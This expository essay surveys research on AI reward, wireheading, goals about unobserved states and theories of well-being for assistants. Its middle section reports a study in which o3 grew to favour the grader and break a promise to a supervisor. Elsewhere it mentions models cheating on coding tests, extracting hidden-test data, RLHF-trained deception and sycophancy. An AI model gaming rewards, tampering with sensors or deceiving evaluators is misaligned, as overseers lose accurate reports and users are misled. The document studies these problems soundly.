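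Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The program assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that values losing at 1. Both value the neutral position at 0. The program can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the second function fits that report, so the program would treat it as the one its designers intended and value the loss at 1.

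Their solution is to restrict the agent to actions that do not bias its evidence. In any state that an action might lead to, the probability of each reward must match what the agent's beliefs about its designers' values imply:

*B(r|s)* = *C(r|s)*

After fixing the sensor, the chess program would be certain of receiving 1. But it gives only a 1/3 chance to losing being worth 1, so the rule forbids the trick. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for the actions the rule allows, the value of an action comes to

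Σ *B(s|a)* × *C(u)* × *u(s)*

with the sum running over states and candidate functions. The reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not make a person more confident that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Wireheading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

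The method works only if the agent's two sets of probabilities agree whenever its sensors are working, at least one available action satisfies the rule, and the sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with them. The agent may still have a reason to tamper if one of the candidate functions assigns value to the sensor reading itself. Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a small simulation with 20 states and 10 candidate functions. The reward agent always tampered, while under most settings the rule left the new agent only honest states to choose from. They call their results a tentative starting point because the agent acts only once and they had no robust way to choose the starting probabilities.

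### Can rewards express every goal?

Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a reward received over time. This resembles the claim that a utility function can represent whatever a person values. David Silver and colleagues went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), suggesting that maximising reward could be enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. To keep a kitchen clean, for example, a robot would have to recognise objects, plan its work and remember where things belong. A reward for cleanliness might lead it to learn all of these abilities without a separate goal for each.

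The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal or purpose. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly what goals have to be like for it to hold, rather than declare it simply true or false. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such conditions require a goal to consist of preferences between possible outcomes, and they rule out outcomes that are incomparable or incommensurable. The woman who had no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, even after somebody added a dollar to the egg, breaks this condition, so neither a reward nor a utility function can express her preferences.

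Rewards have a further limitation because they arrive one step at a time. In the standard setting, each reward depends only on the current situation and action, and is called a "Markov" reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. They also give efficient algorithms that decide whether such rewards can express a given task and, if so, construct them. Their results assume a finite environment that the designer knows precisely.

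Some tasks cannot be specified by adding up rewards. Suppose a robot has to put a bin beside the door in each of two offices, and the bins must be either both on the left or both on the right. Let *L*₁ and *R*₁ be the rewards for left and right in the first office, and *L*₂ and *R*₂ those in the second. The designer needs both acceptable totals, *L*₁ + *L*₂ and *R*₁ + *R*₂, to be higher than both unacceptable ones, *L*₁ + *R*₂ and *R*₁ + *L*₂. No choice of rewards can achieve this, because the two acceptable totals add up to the same amount as the two unacceptable ones, *L*₁ + *L*₂ + *R*₁ + *R*₂.

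The designer can fix this by including where the robot put the first bin in its state, so that the second reward can depend on it. Similarly, the polite guest had a utility function once her outcomes included which piece of fruit she had left for her friend.

Even a reward that expresses the designer's goal perfectly will not stop a robot from covering its sensor. The designer can specify a reward of 0 for a dirty room with a covered sensor, but the robot receives the reward its sensor delivers, which is 1.

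### Reward as a training signal

Ring and Orseau's agent maximises reward because they defined it that way. Developers of real systems use reward to train a neural network, and the network may end up pursuing something other than reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it usually will.

Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, much as "utility" does. He proposes "cognition-updater" instead, because reward changes the agent during training. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as recognising it and reaching for it. The robot need not represent the button at all. If it later discovers the button and could press it, its training has not taught it to act for the sake of button presses. It may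 even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish. Yudkowsky turned down the pills that simulate scientific discovery for a similar reason.

Training favours agents that get the most reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not aim at reward, because training equally favours aiming at anything that goes along with it. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, a robot that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. Something similar happened in a 2022 experiment, where an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right through each level instead.

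Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods end up maximising reward, but these proofs assume that the agent explores its options very thoroughly. Turner says that if these proofs applied to people, the existence of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it.

Turner later limited his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour without having it predict rewards from a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward by design, so he does not contradict Ring and Orseau. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward *is* the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. This seems clearest for agents that plan by predicting their own rewards, as in Everitt and Hutter's first formula.

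Turner expects that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, so they must care about the experience to some degree. But he thinks they also learn to care about other things, such as dogs, and that this is why they usually don't wirehead.

He also says that he had not analysed systems that start out as language models. Unlike the robot, these systems have been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before anyone starts to reward them. A model can therefore take into account what will get a high score from the start of reward training, and that training can strengthen the habit if it leads to more reward.

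### What trained models pursue

A model that aims to do what its users want will behave like one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader, the program that scores its work, rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used a method much like Batson's to separate the two aims in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what a model believed the grader would reward, then checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

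The researchers taught the models the grader's preference through training, because when the prompt stated it, models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one style of code and users who preferred another, and for the other copy these preferences were reversed. The documents had to mention the users because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

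Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader more as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set users against the company's leadership, with no grader involved.

A further experiment set honesty against success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

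| | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often with no documents as with documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It became honest when the documents said that honesty would score well, even though they also said that the company's leaders preferred it to finish the task.

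The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training. When choosing a coding style, one shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15, compared with 2. Research from 2025 had already found models whose written reasoning included plans to cheat on coding tests. In a 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, a model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

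The rise during training was measured in only one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly indicated that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

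These results show that beliefs about reward can strongly influence a trained model, and one of them seems to count against Turner's view. By his definition, an agent optimises reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The cleaning robot that covers its sensor does this. The late version of o3 made a similar choice when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It usually kept its promise, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished. Unlike covering a sensor, however, keeping a promise does not interfere with the grader, and one kind of choice cannot show that the model would reliably put reward first.

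A model may also seek the grader's approval as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish this from valuing approval for its own sake. Suzie's interest in Frank was ambiguous in the same way until her father sent her the concert tickets. An equivalent test would convince a model that the grader could no longer affect anything else the model was pursuing, then check whether the model still tried to please the grader.

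## How can an agent be given goals about things it cannot observe?

A designer can give the cleaning robot a utility function over states of the room instead of a reward, but the robot still learns about the room only through its sensor. To work out *u(s)*, it has to estimate the state *s* from what it has seen and done, using a model of how the world produces the robot's observations.

People routinely have goals about things they cannot observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. He wants them to be happy and judges from his mental model of the house that they are. Because he cares about the dogs, he would avoid anything that gave him a false idea of how they were.

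### The diamond in the vault

Suppose an agent must protect a diamond in a vault that it watches through a camera. A skilled thief would leave a glass copy, so the camera image will look the same whether or not the real diamond is there. The chance of such a theft is 0.10 without a guard and 0.01 with one. The agent gets a utility of 1 if the diamond is still there at the end, and using a guard subtracts 0.02.

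| | Utility depends on the camera image | Utility depends on the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1 | 0.90 |
| Guard | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 | 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 |

Even if both agents have the same beliefs about thieves, the first will never pay for a guard, however cheap, because a guard doesn't change the picture. The second would pay up to 0.09, the amount by which a guard raises the probability that the diamond is still there, even though it may never find out whether the money was well spent.

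### Hibbard's two steps

A programmer can write the second agent's utility function easily if she also writes its model of the world, because she can include a variable for the diamond. An agent that learns its own model is harder, since nobody knows in advance what the model will contain. Hibbard proposed that such an agent first infer a model and then compute utility from it. In more detail, the agent does the following:

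1. During a training period, it acts so as to learn about its environment.
2. It picks the model that best explains its history of actions and observations, with a preference for shorter models.
3. It searches the model for something that matches a specification from its designers, such as "John Smith" and his health. The specification could include a description, a photograph or a recording.
4. From then on, it chooses actions for their effect on whatever matched.

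Write *h* for the agent's history, *q* for its model, and *z* for a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. Then

*u(h)* = Σ *P(z|h, q)* × *u_q(h, z)*

where the sum runs over all the sequences *z*. In the vault, *z* records whether the diamond is there, so *u(h)* is the probability that it is, minus the cost of any guard.

The value *u(h)* depends on the agent's actions and its model as well as its observations. The same picture of a diamond has a value of 0.97 if the agent has hired a guard and 0.90 if it hasn't. If the agent then learns that the guard works for the thieves, *u(h)* falls, although the agent cares about the diamond exactly as before. An agent with a fixed table of values for histories would keep paying the guard.

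Hibbard argues that this kind of agent will not use a delusion box to replace its observations. In one of his two examples, a switch that the agent can observe directly stays in position for four steps and then moves at random to one of two positions, possibly the same one. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages

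(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

If the agent feeds itself pictures instead, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It therefore does not tamper with its observations. It also remembers its own actions, so it would know that a picture it had made contained no information about the switch.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the point for all agents. In both, the agent scores by matching a variable in its environment that changes partly at random, so it always benefits from accurate information. He notes that an agent in a fully predictable environment would have no reason to keep watching once its model was accurate. An agent that could do nothing about a theft would also not care whether its camera worked. If the designers' specification happened to match the camera image, the agent would value the image, much as Everitt and Hutter showed for utility functions over states.

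Hibbard proves that the agent would not later rewrite its utility function to make it easier to satisfy, because it would judge the change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program.

More seriously, as Hibbard also acknowledges, the specification may match nothing in the learned model. If the agent in the vault example has seen only camera images, a variable for the real diamond would not improve its predictions, and because the agent prefers shorter models, it would leave the variable out. His other example avoids this because the hidden variable the agent values shows up in its observations one step later. An agent that also read about burglaries and watched jewellers test stones would have more reason to distinguish diamonds from glass.

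*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts models of a changing world by the purpose of their internal states, such as prediction, planning or memory, and notes that this purpose determines what a state keeps and discards. A learned model can therefore predict well even if it has discarded the thing its designers wanted the agent to care about. Even a good model is an approximation, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility function computed from it can only approximate what the designers intended.

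### The pointers problem

Designers may not be able to write down what people value, so they might want an agent to learn it from people. But people's values depend on their models of the world. These models include latent variables, which are quantities people infer rather than observe directly, such as whether someone else is happy. John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables and hardly at all about the light that reaches our eyes. An agent that wants to help someone has to find what that person's latent variables correspond to in its own model or in the world, if anything.

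The obvious ways of asking people what they value can go wrong. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When another set of pictures includes a news report about mass graves, she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news.

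Something similar can happen when developers train a system on human judgements of its behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Emmons and his colleagues, considers cases where the people judging see only part of what the system did. It proves that, under certain conditions, the training is guaranteed to produce systems that make their performance look better than it was, go too far in justifying their behaviour to make an impression, or do both.

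If the AI asked people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures, they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit their models of the world at all. Wentworth points out that premodern thinkers' models may have had no place even for the idea of genetic engineering.

We also can't always tell what people value by watching what they do. A woman may care about strangers whom none of her choices will ever affect, so we can't learn from her choices how much she cares about them. More generally, as the discussion under Wentworth's essay points out, we can average any utility function over its latent variables, as in Hibbard's formula, to get a function of observations and actions that leads to exactly the same behaviour. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell which of the two functions the agent has.

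Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. Suppose the owner of the diamond wants it kept safe because she believes her grandmother's spirit lives in it. The agent's model contains the stone but not the spirit, so what she values is missing from it. If the agent adopts her model instead, it may make bad predictions. Wentworth called this kind of problem the main conceptual barrier to building AI that does what people want, and his essay does not offer a solution.

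One reply is that a person can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, even if she believes there are none. Her utility function then covers worlds with and without ghosts, and the agent only needs to use the right probabilities. This works for an isolated belief, but it helps less when someone justifies nearly everything she values by the need to keep her ancestors happy. If she learned that her ancestors no longer existed, she might abandon those values, find other reasons for them, or reinterpret her ancestors' happiness as something more abstract.

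Abram Demski, whose posts gave the problem its name, thinks the right answer depends on the person. He wants an AI to learn how people would want it to handle such cases if they reflected on them. This approach is more promising than a fixed rule for matching variables, but the AI would have to learn both people's values and their views about changing their minds.

### When the model changes

An agent can face this problem on its own when it replaces its model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, because a model's ontology is the set of things it contains. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly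 defined atoms for its utility function to apply to.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into the old one and use the old utility function there:

*U*_new(*s*) = expected value of *U*_old(*φ(s)*)

The map *φ* gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old one. De Blanc also uses a second map from old states to new ones. He chooses the pair so that predictions change as little as possible when the agent makes them through the other model. For example, the agent could translate a state in the new model into the old one, predict the effect of moving left, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect in the new model directly. De Blanc applies the same test in the other direction, for every action and for what the agent would observe.

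He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program found this translation:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility |
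|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as its designers would presumably want. The result would be less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The new fourth square would then be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. That is a reasonable guess, but the designers might have had another square in mind, and the two models don't contain enough information to tell.

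De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only when the old and new models have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it would take too much computation for large models. A translation also can't restore a distinction that the new model has lost. If the new model represents a real diamond and a glass copy by the same state, *U*_new has to give them the same utility.

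Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the problem by asking which variables will survive a change of model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whichever ones he uses. She can have it if her variable meets two conditions:

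- Mediation: once we know the variable, one part of the observations tells us nothing more about the others.
- Redundancy: each part of the observations is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Two samples taken far apart have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about one sample from the details of the other. Bob's latent variables also have to explain everything the samples have in common. Since we can determine the temperature from either sample, Bob's variables must contain it. If de Blanc's agent had defined its goal by a variable like this, it would have a better chance of finding the temperature in its quantum model.

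Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other kind of variable provides this guarantee when Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Bob could use one of the samples as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be recoverable from each sample alone. Their results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which matters because the conditions rarely hold exactly in useful examples.

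But some observations have no such variable behind them, and the diamond is a difficult case. Neither Monday's camera image nor Tuesday's shows whether the diamond is real, so redundancy fails. The agent guarding the vault needs a goal about something that leaves almost no evidence, and the theorem is most useful for things that leave evidence in many places.

### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

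The agent can sometimes get more evidence by opening the vault and testing the stone. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents like this. At each step, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and moves to a new state. The agent doesn't see its reward, which depends on the state. Kosoy's example is Alice in Dominica, who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and usually can't see the result.

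Without further restrictions, an agent may be unable to learn what to do. Kosoy describes a case with two actions, one of which always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The agent gets the same observation whichever action it takes, so it cannot learn which is better, however many times it tries both.

The agent's preference is still meaningful. The father preferred that his daughter thrive although he would never learn whether she did, and he could act on that preference because he knew the probabilities. The agent with two actions does not know the probabilities and has no way to learn them.

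Kosoy therefore defines a state by what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions. Two states count as one, and get the same reward, if they would produce the same observations with the same probabilities whatever the agent did. If a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs. Small differences in what the agent could observe, including in the very distant future, also must not cause sudden jumps in reward.

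Kosoy's first theorem is that rewards of this kind are exactly the ones that some experiment could estimate. For any such reward, the agent can run a procedure that eventually ends and gives an estimate that is right on average. The estimate is for the state in which the experiment began, since the experiment may change that state. Kosoy imagines an agent that has to make paperclips inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. The agent can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin any paperclips already made. To succeed, the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and leave its paperclips unseen.

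The second theorem concerns how well an agent can learn to get such rewards. Kosoy compares its expected utility with that of an agent that knew from the start how the environment worked, and calls the difference regret. Let *γ* be how much each step's reward counts relative to the one before it. As *γ* approaches 1, so that the agent cares more about the distant future, regret per step falls to zero at least as fast as a multiple of

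∛[(1 − *γ*) × ln(1/(1 − *γ*))]

This expression is about 0.36 when *γ* is 0.99 and 0.10 when *γ* is 0.9999. The agent that achieves the result works in episodes. In each episode, it picks a hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if the hypothesis were true. Between episodes, it runs an experiment to estimate the reward.

The theorem makes several demanding assumptions:

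- The number of states is finite, and the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers.
- The agent can see which state it is in, but may not know what the state means. Kosoy's example is a robot that has to sort balls by weight and can tell gold from silver, but doesn't know which is heavier until it does an experiment.
- The average time needed to estimate a reward has a fixed limit.
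- No action can do permanent damage.

The last assumption does not hold for the vault if a stolen diamond never comes back. The agent would then have only one chance to learn that it needed a guard.

Other researchers have since studied how an agent should explore when it sees only some of its rewards. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalises this setting. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that unfamiliar actions will turn out well. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that this can fail when rewards are sometimes hidden, because the agent may stop exploring before it has resolved its uncertainty.

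In one example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one far away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button that brings penalties. An agent that already knew the values would ignore the button and take the large coin, but a learning agent has to push it, even though this looks like a bad move. Parisi and colleagues propose a new method of exploration for such cases, though it does not help with facts that no action can reveal.

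### Goals that outlast the agent

Kosoy's definition has trouble with self-sacrifice. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. A simple way to represent the robot's destruction is to have it receive one special observation from then on. But then every way of being destroyed leads to the same future observations, and so to the same reward, whether the person lives or dies. This reward function cannot express the preference of the mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck.

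Kosoy considers dropping the requirement that the agent be able to learn everything by experiment, though this would mean losing the guarantee about regret. She also suggests giving the agent an adviser who can recommend when the agent should sacrifice itself, but leaves the mathematics for later.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also consider the agent's death in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extend AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises its reward, to any continuous utility function over its history of actions and observations, and prove that a best policy exists. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at a certain point. Researchers can interpret this as ignorance about what happens next or as the agent's death, in which case they need to assign a utility to the history that ends there. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the death interpretation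 and find that the ignorance interpretation can be somewhat easier to compute.

If its utility function assigns values to histories that end, a bodyguard robot could value stepping in front of bullets as its last act. Its designers would still have to work out how likely the person was to have survived, given each such history. The mathematics allows a utility function that includes this estimate, such as one like Hibbard's, but does not provide the model needed to make it.

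Kosoy's review of Wentworth's essay sketches a way for an agent to keep the same goal through many changes of model. The agent starts with a deliberately vague model that contains whatever it values, and every more detailed hypothesis must include a map back to that model. The utility function then applies to all the hypotheses. To help a person, an AI would use her starting beliefs as well as her utility function, and would do better than she could because it had other sensors, other actions and more computing power. But the vague model never changes, so if it includes the grandmother's spirit, every hypothesis must also include something that corresponds to the spirit.

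In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel let hypotheses differ about what the world physically contains and define an agent's goals by which computations the universe runs. In the original version, running more computations could never make things worse, so an agent could not prefer that a life of pure suffering never happen. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove this restriction. If minds are computations, an agent could then care about strangers without relying on a particular theory of physics. But a diamond is not obviously a computation, so the vault's owner would still need another way to specify what she wants the agent to guard.

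## Should an agent acting for people maximise their happiness, their preferences or something else?

Even if designers could give an agent any goal they liked, including one about things it will never observe, they would still have to choose the goal. If the agent is going to act for people, their happiness is an obvious candidate. The evidence that people want other things does not rule it out, because a hedonist about well-being can accept all of that evidence and still hold that only happiness makes people's lives go better.

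People's aims can differ from what benefits them. A brain injury could leave a man with a sincere wish to lose his friends, forget what he knows and be in pain. If he got what he wanted, his life would go worse. Someone acting for him might do better to ignore his wishes and make him happy.

But suppose the company that offered to double a woman's happiness in exchange for five strangers' lives takes its offer to her AI assistant instead. An assistant that maximises her happiness will accept. She will never hear of the deal, so nobody will have to erase her memory. If hedonism about well-being is true, the assistant has benefited her greatly, but it has also done something in her name that she would have refused to do. A theory of well-being is about what is good for her, so we need more than that to decide what someone acting for her may do.

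### The stranger on the train

The main rivals to hedonism are preference theories of well-being, which hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. They imply that the father who loses contact with his daughter is better off if she thrives while he believes she is suffering than if she suffers while he believes she is thriving. They also explain why the experience machine might be bad for someone who wants real friends, and they let each person decide what a good life is for her.

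In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit raised the best-known difficulty for preference theories of well-being. In his example, you meet a stranger on a train who has a disease that will probably kill him. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover. You never see or hear of him again, but years later he recovers. Your wish has come true, so a theory that counts every preference implies that his recovery made your life go better, and it is hard to see how it did.

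There is nothing wrong with your wish, and a utility function can represent it by giving a higher number to the outcome where he recovers. The problem arises only if we treat that number as a measure of *your* good, which is the confusion Broome blamed on the word "utility". Defenders of preference theories have tried to avoid this problem by counting only some preferences.

Some of them count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes it will hardly affect his health. His informed preference is not to smoke. But knowing more would not change your wish about the stranger. It also would not necessarily help someone who wants above all to count blades of grass, gets no pleasure from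 it, and is not mistaken about anything.

Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's own life, which excludes the stranger. But it is not always easy to tell which preferences those are. Parfit describes an exile who will never learn what became of his children. If their lives go badly partly because of how he brought them up, he has failed at something he tried to do with his own life, which is bad for him. If an avalanche kills one of them, it is much less clear that his own life has gone worse, however much he wanted them all to live.

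A stricter proposal is that nothing can benefit a person unless it affects her experience. A preference theorist who accepts this can say that a fulfilled wish benefits someone only if she also experiences its fulfilment. The father's four outcomes show how the theories differ, counting only his wish that his daughter thrive:

| The daughter | What the father believes | Benefit on hedonism | Benefit if every preference counts | Benefit if he must also experience it |
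|---|---|---|---|---|
| thrives | she thrives | yes | yes | yes |
| thrives | she suffers | no | yes | no |
| suffers | she thrives | yes | no | no |
| suffers | she suffers | no | no | no |

The last column matches most people's judgement about Kagan's two businessmen, since the deceived man feels loved but isn't. It also resembles Yudkowsky's view that a scientific discovery is valuable only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. But it implies that the father gets no benefit from his daughter's thriving if he believes she is suffering, although he would take large risks to bring that outcome about.

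Objective list theories hold that things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them. That explains what the grass-counter is missing, but it is hard to believe that a contented hermit would benefit from friends he finds tiresome. Some philosophers therefore say that a person benefits from worthwhile things only if she enjoys them.

These repairs may make preference theories more plausible as accounts of well-being, but some of them make worse instructions for an assistant. If the assistant counts only what affects the woman's experience, it will accept the company's offer, because the five deaths will not affect her experience. If it counts only preferences about her own life, its answer depends on whether "I don't want people to die for my pleasure" is a preference about her life or theirs. If it counts all her informed preferences, it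 will refuse. An agent that is supposed to do what she would do should count her concern for the strangers even if their survival does not benefit her.

### Making people happy by changing them

Before he worked on model-based utility functions, Hibbard proposed giving machines the goal of human happiness. In 2001 he suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then receive rewards when people were happy and penalties when they were not. Yudkowsky replied that a very powerful machine built to produce smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

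A better detector would rule out the pictures, but it would not stop the machine from altering people. Suppose it can measure happiness perfectly, and a woman has 5 units of happiness a day. By operating on her brain, the machine could raise this to 9, at a total cost of 40 units of misery before and during the operation. Over *n* days, it compares

no operation: 5*n*

operation: 9*n* − 40

The operation scores higher when *n* is greater than 10, so a machine that plans for the rest of her life will operate. She may be horrified at the idea, but her horror counts only while she feels it, and the operation can also remove the horror.

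In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about an agent that maximises the sum of a person's moment-by-moment evaluations and can permanently change how she evaluates things. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it will make the change whenever doing so lets it achieve a higher average evaluation than the best it could achieve without the change. This holds even if the agent is not hostile and reads her feelings correctly. The proof covers a simple setting with a finite number of states, no chance events and only two ways of evaluating things.

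A convinced hedonist might welcome the operation, because the woman really would be happier, and he could attribute her reluctance to a bias in favour of the life she knows. An assistant that added up everybody's happiness, as Bentham did, would refuse the company's offer, but it would also have a reason to operate on everyone. People who would refuse the experience machine have not asked for this, and a theory of what is good for them is not enough to justify doing it against their will.

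Hibbard later took up the problem himself in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which calls it "corrupting the reward generator" because people generate the machine's reward and the machine corrupts them. The book proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. The machine could then evaluate the operation by what people think of it before they undergo it. In the preface, Hibbard hopes that people will use AI to find meaning through scientific discovery instead of pursuing "a hedonistic dead end".

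Developers of current AI systems cannot measure happiness directly and often use signs of approval instead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

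Immediate approval is a poor measure of both happiness and preference. Someone with a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give that answer a thumbs-up. But she will be less happy when the business fails, and she had always wanted it to succeed.

Frequent use can mislead designers in the same way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts before the 2018 American election reported higher well-being than people who kept theirs. A system that treated daily visits as a sign of happiness would have been wrong, at least on average.

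### Learning what people want from what they do

If the agent is to satisfy preferences instead, it has to find out what they are. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. The agent can then try to obtain the inferred reward for that person.

People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually assume that better options are more likely choices rather than certain ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality:

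*P(c)* ∝ exp(*β* × *EU(c)*)

Here *P(c)* is the probability that the person makes choice *c*, *EU(c)* is the expected utility of that choice for her, and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. When *β* is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses the best option.

Suppose Ben buys tuna 88 per cent of the time and anchovies 12 per cent. With two options, the formula gives

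*β* × (*U*(tuna) − *U*(anchovies)) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

If *β* is 1, tuna is worth 2 units more to Ben than anchovies. But the same purchases would fit a *β* of −1 and a Ben who values tuna 2 units less than anchovies, because −1 × −2 is also 2. That Ben would systematically pick what he likes less, which is absurd, but his purchases alone do not rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a general preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem, and suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An agent could then treat a hasty choice as weaker evidence of what someone prefers than a carefully considered one.

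In a related example from de Font-Reaulx, Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An agent that knows he hates anchovies can infer that he made a mistake. The agent has to consider what Ben believes as well as what he wants when it interprets his actions.

His main criticism is that inverse reinforcement learning confuses reward with value. By reward he means the value something has for a person in itself, while its total value includes what she expects it to lead to. He writes the total value of an outcome *o* as

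*V(o)* = *r(o)* + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

where *r(o)* is its value in itself, and the sum adds up the difference *o* makes to each further outcome *x* that she cares about.

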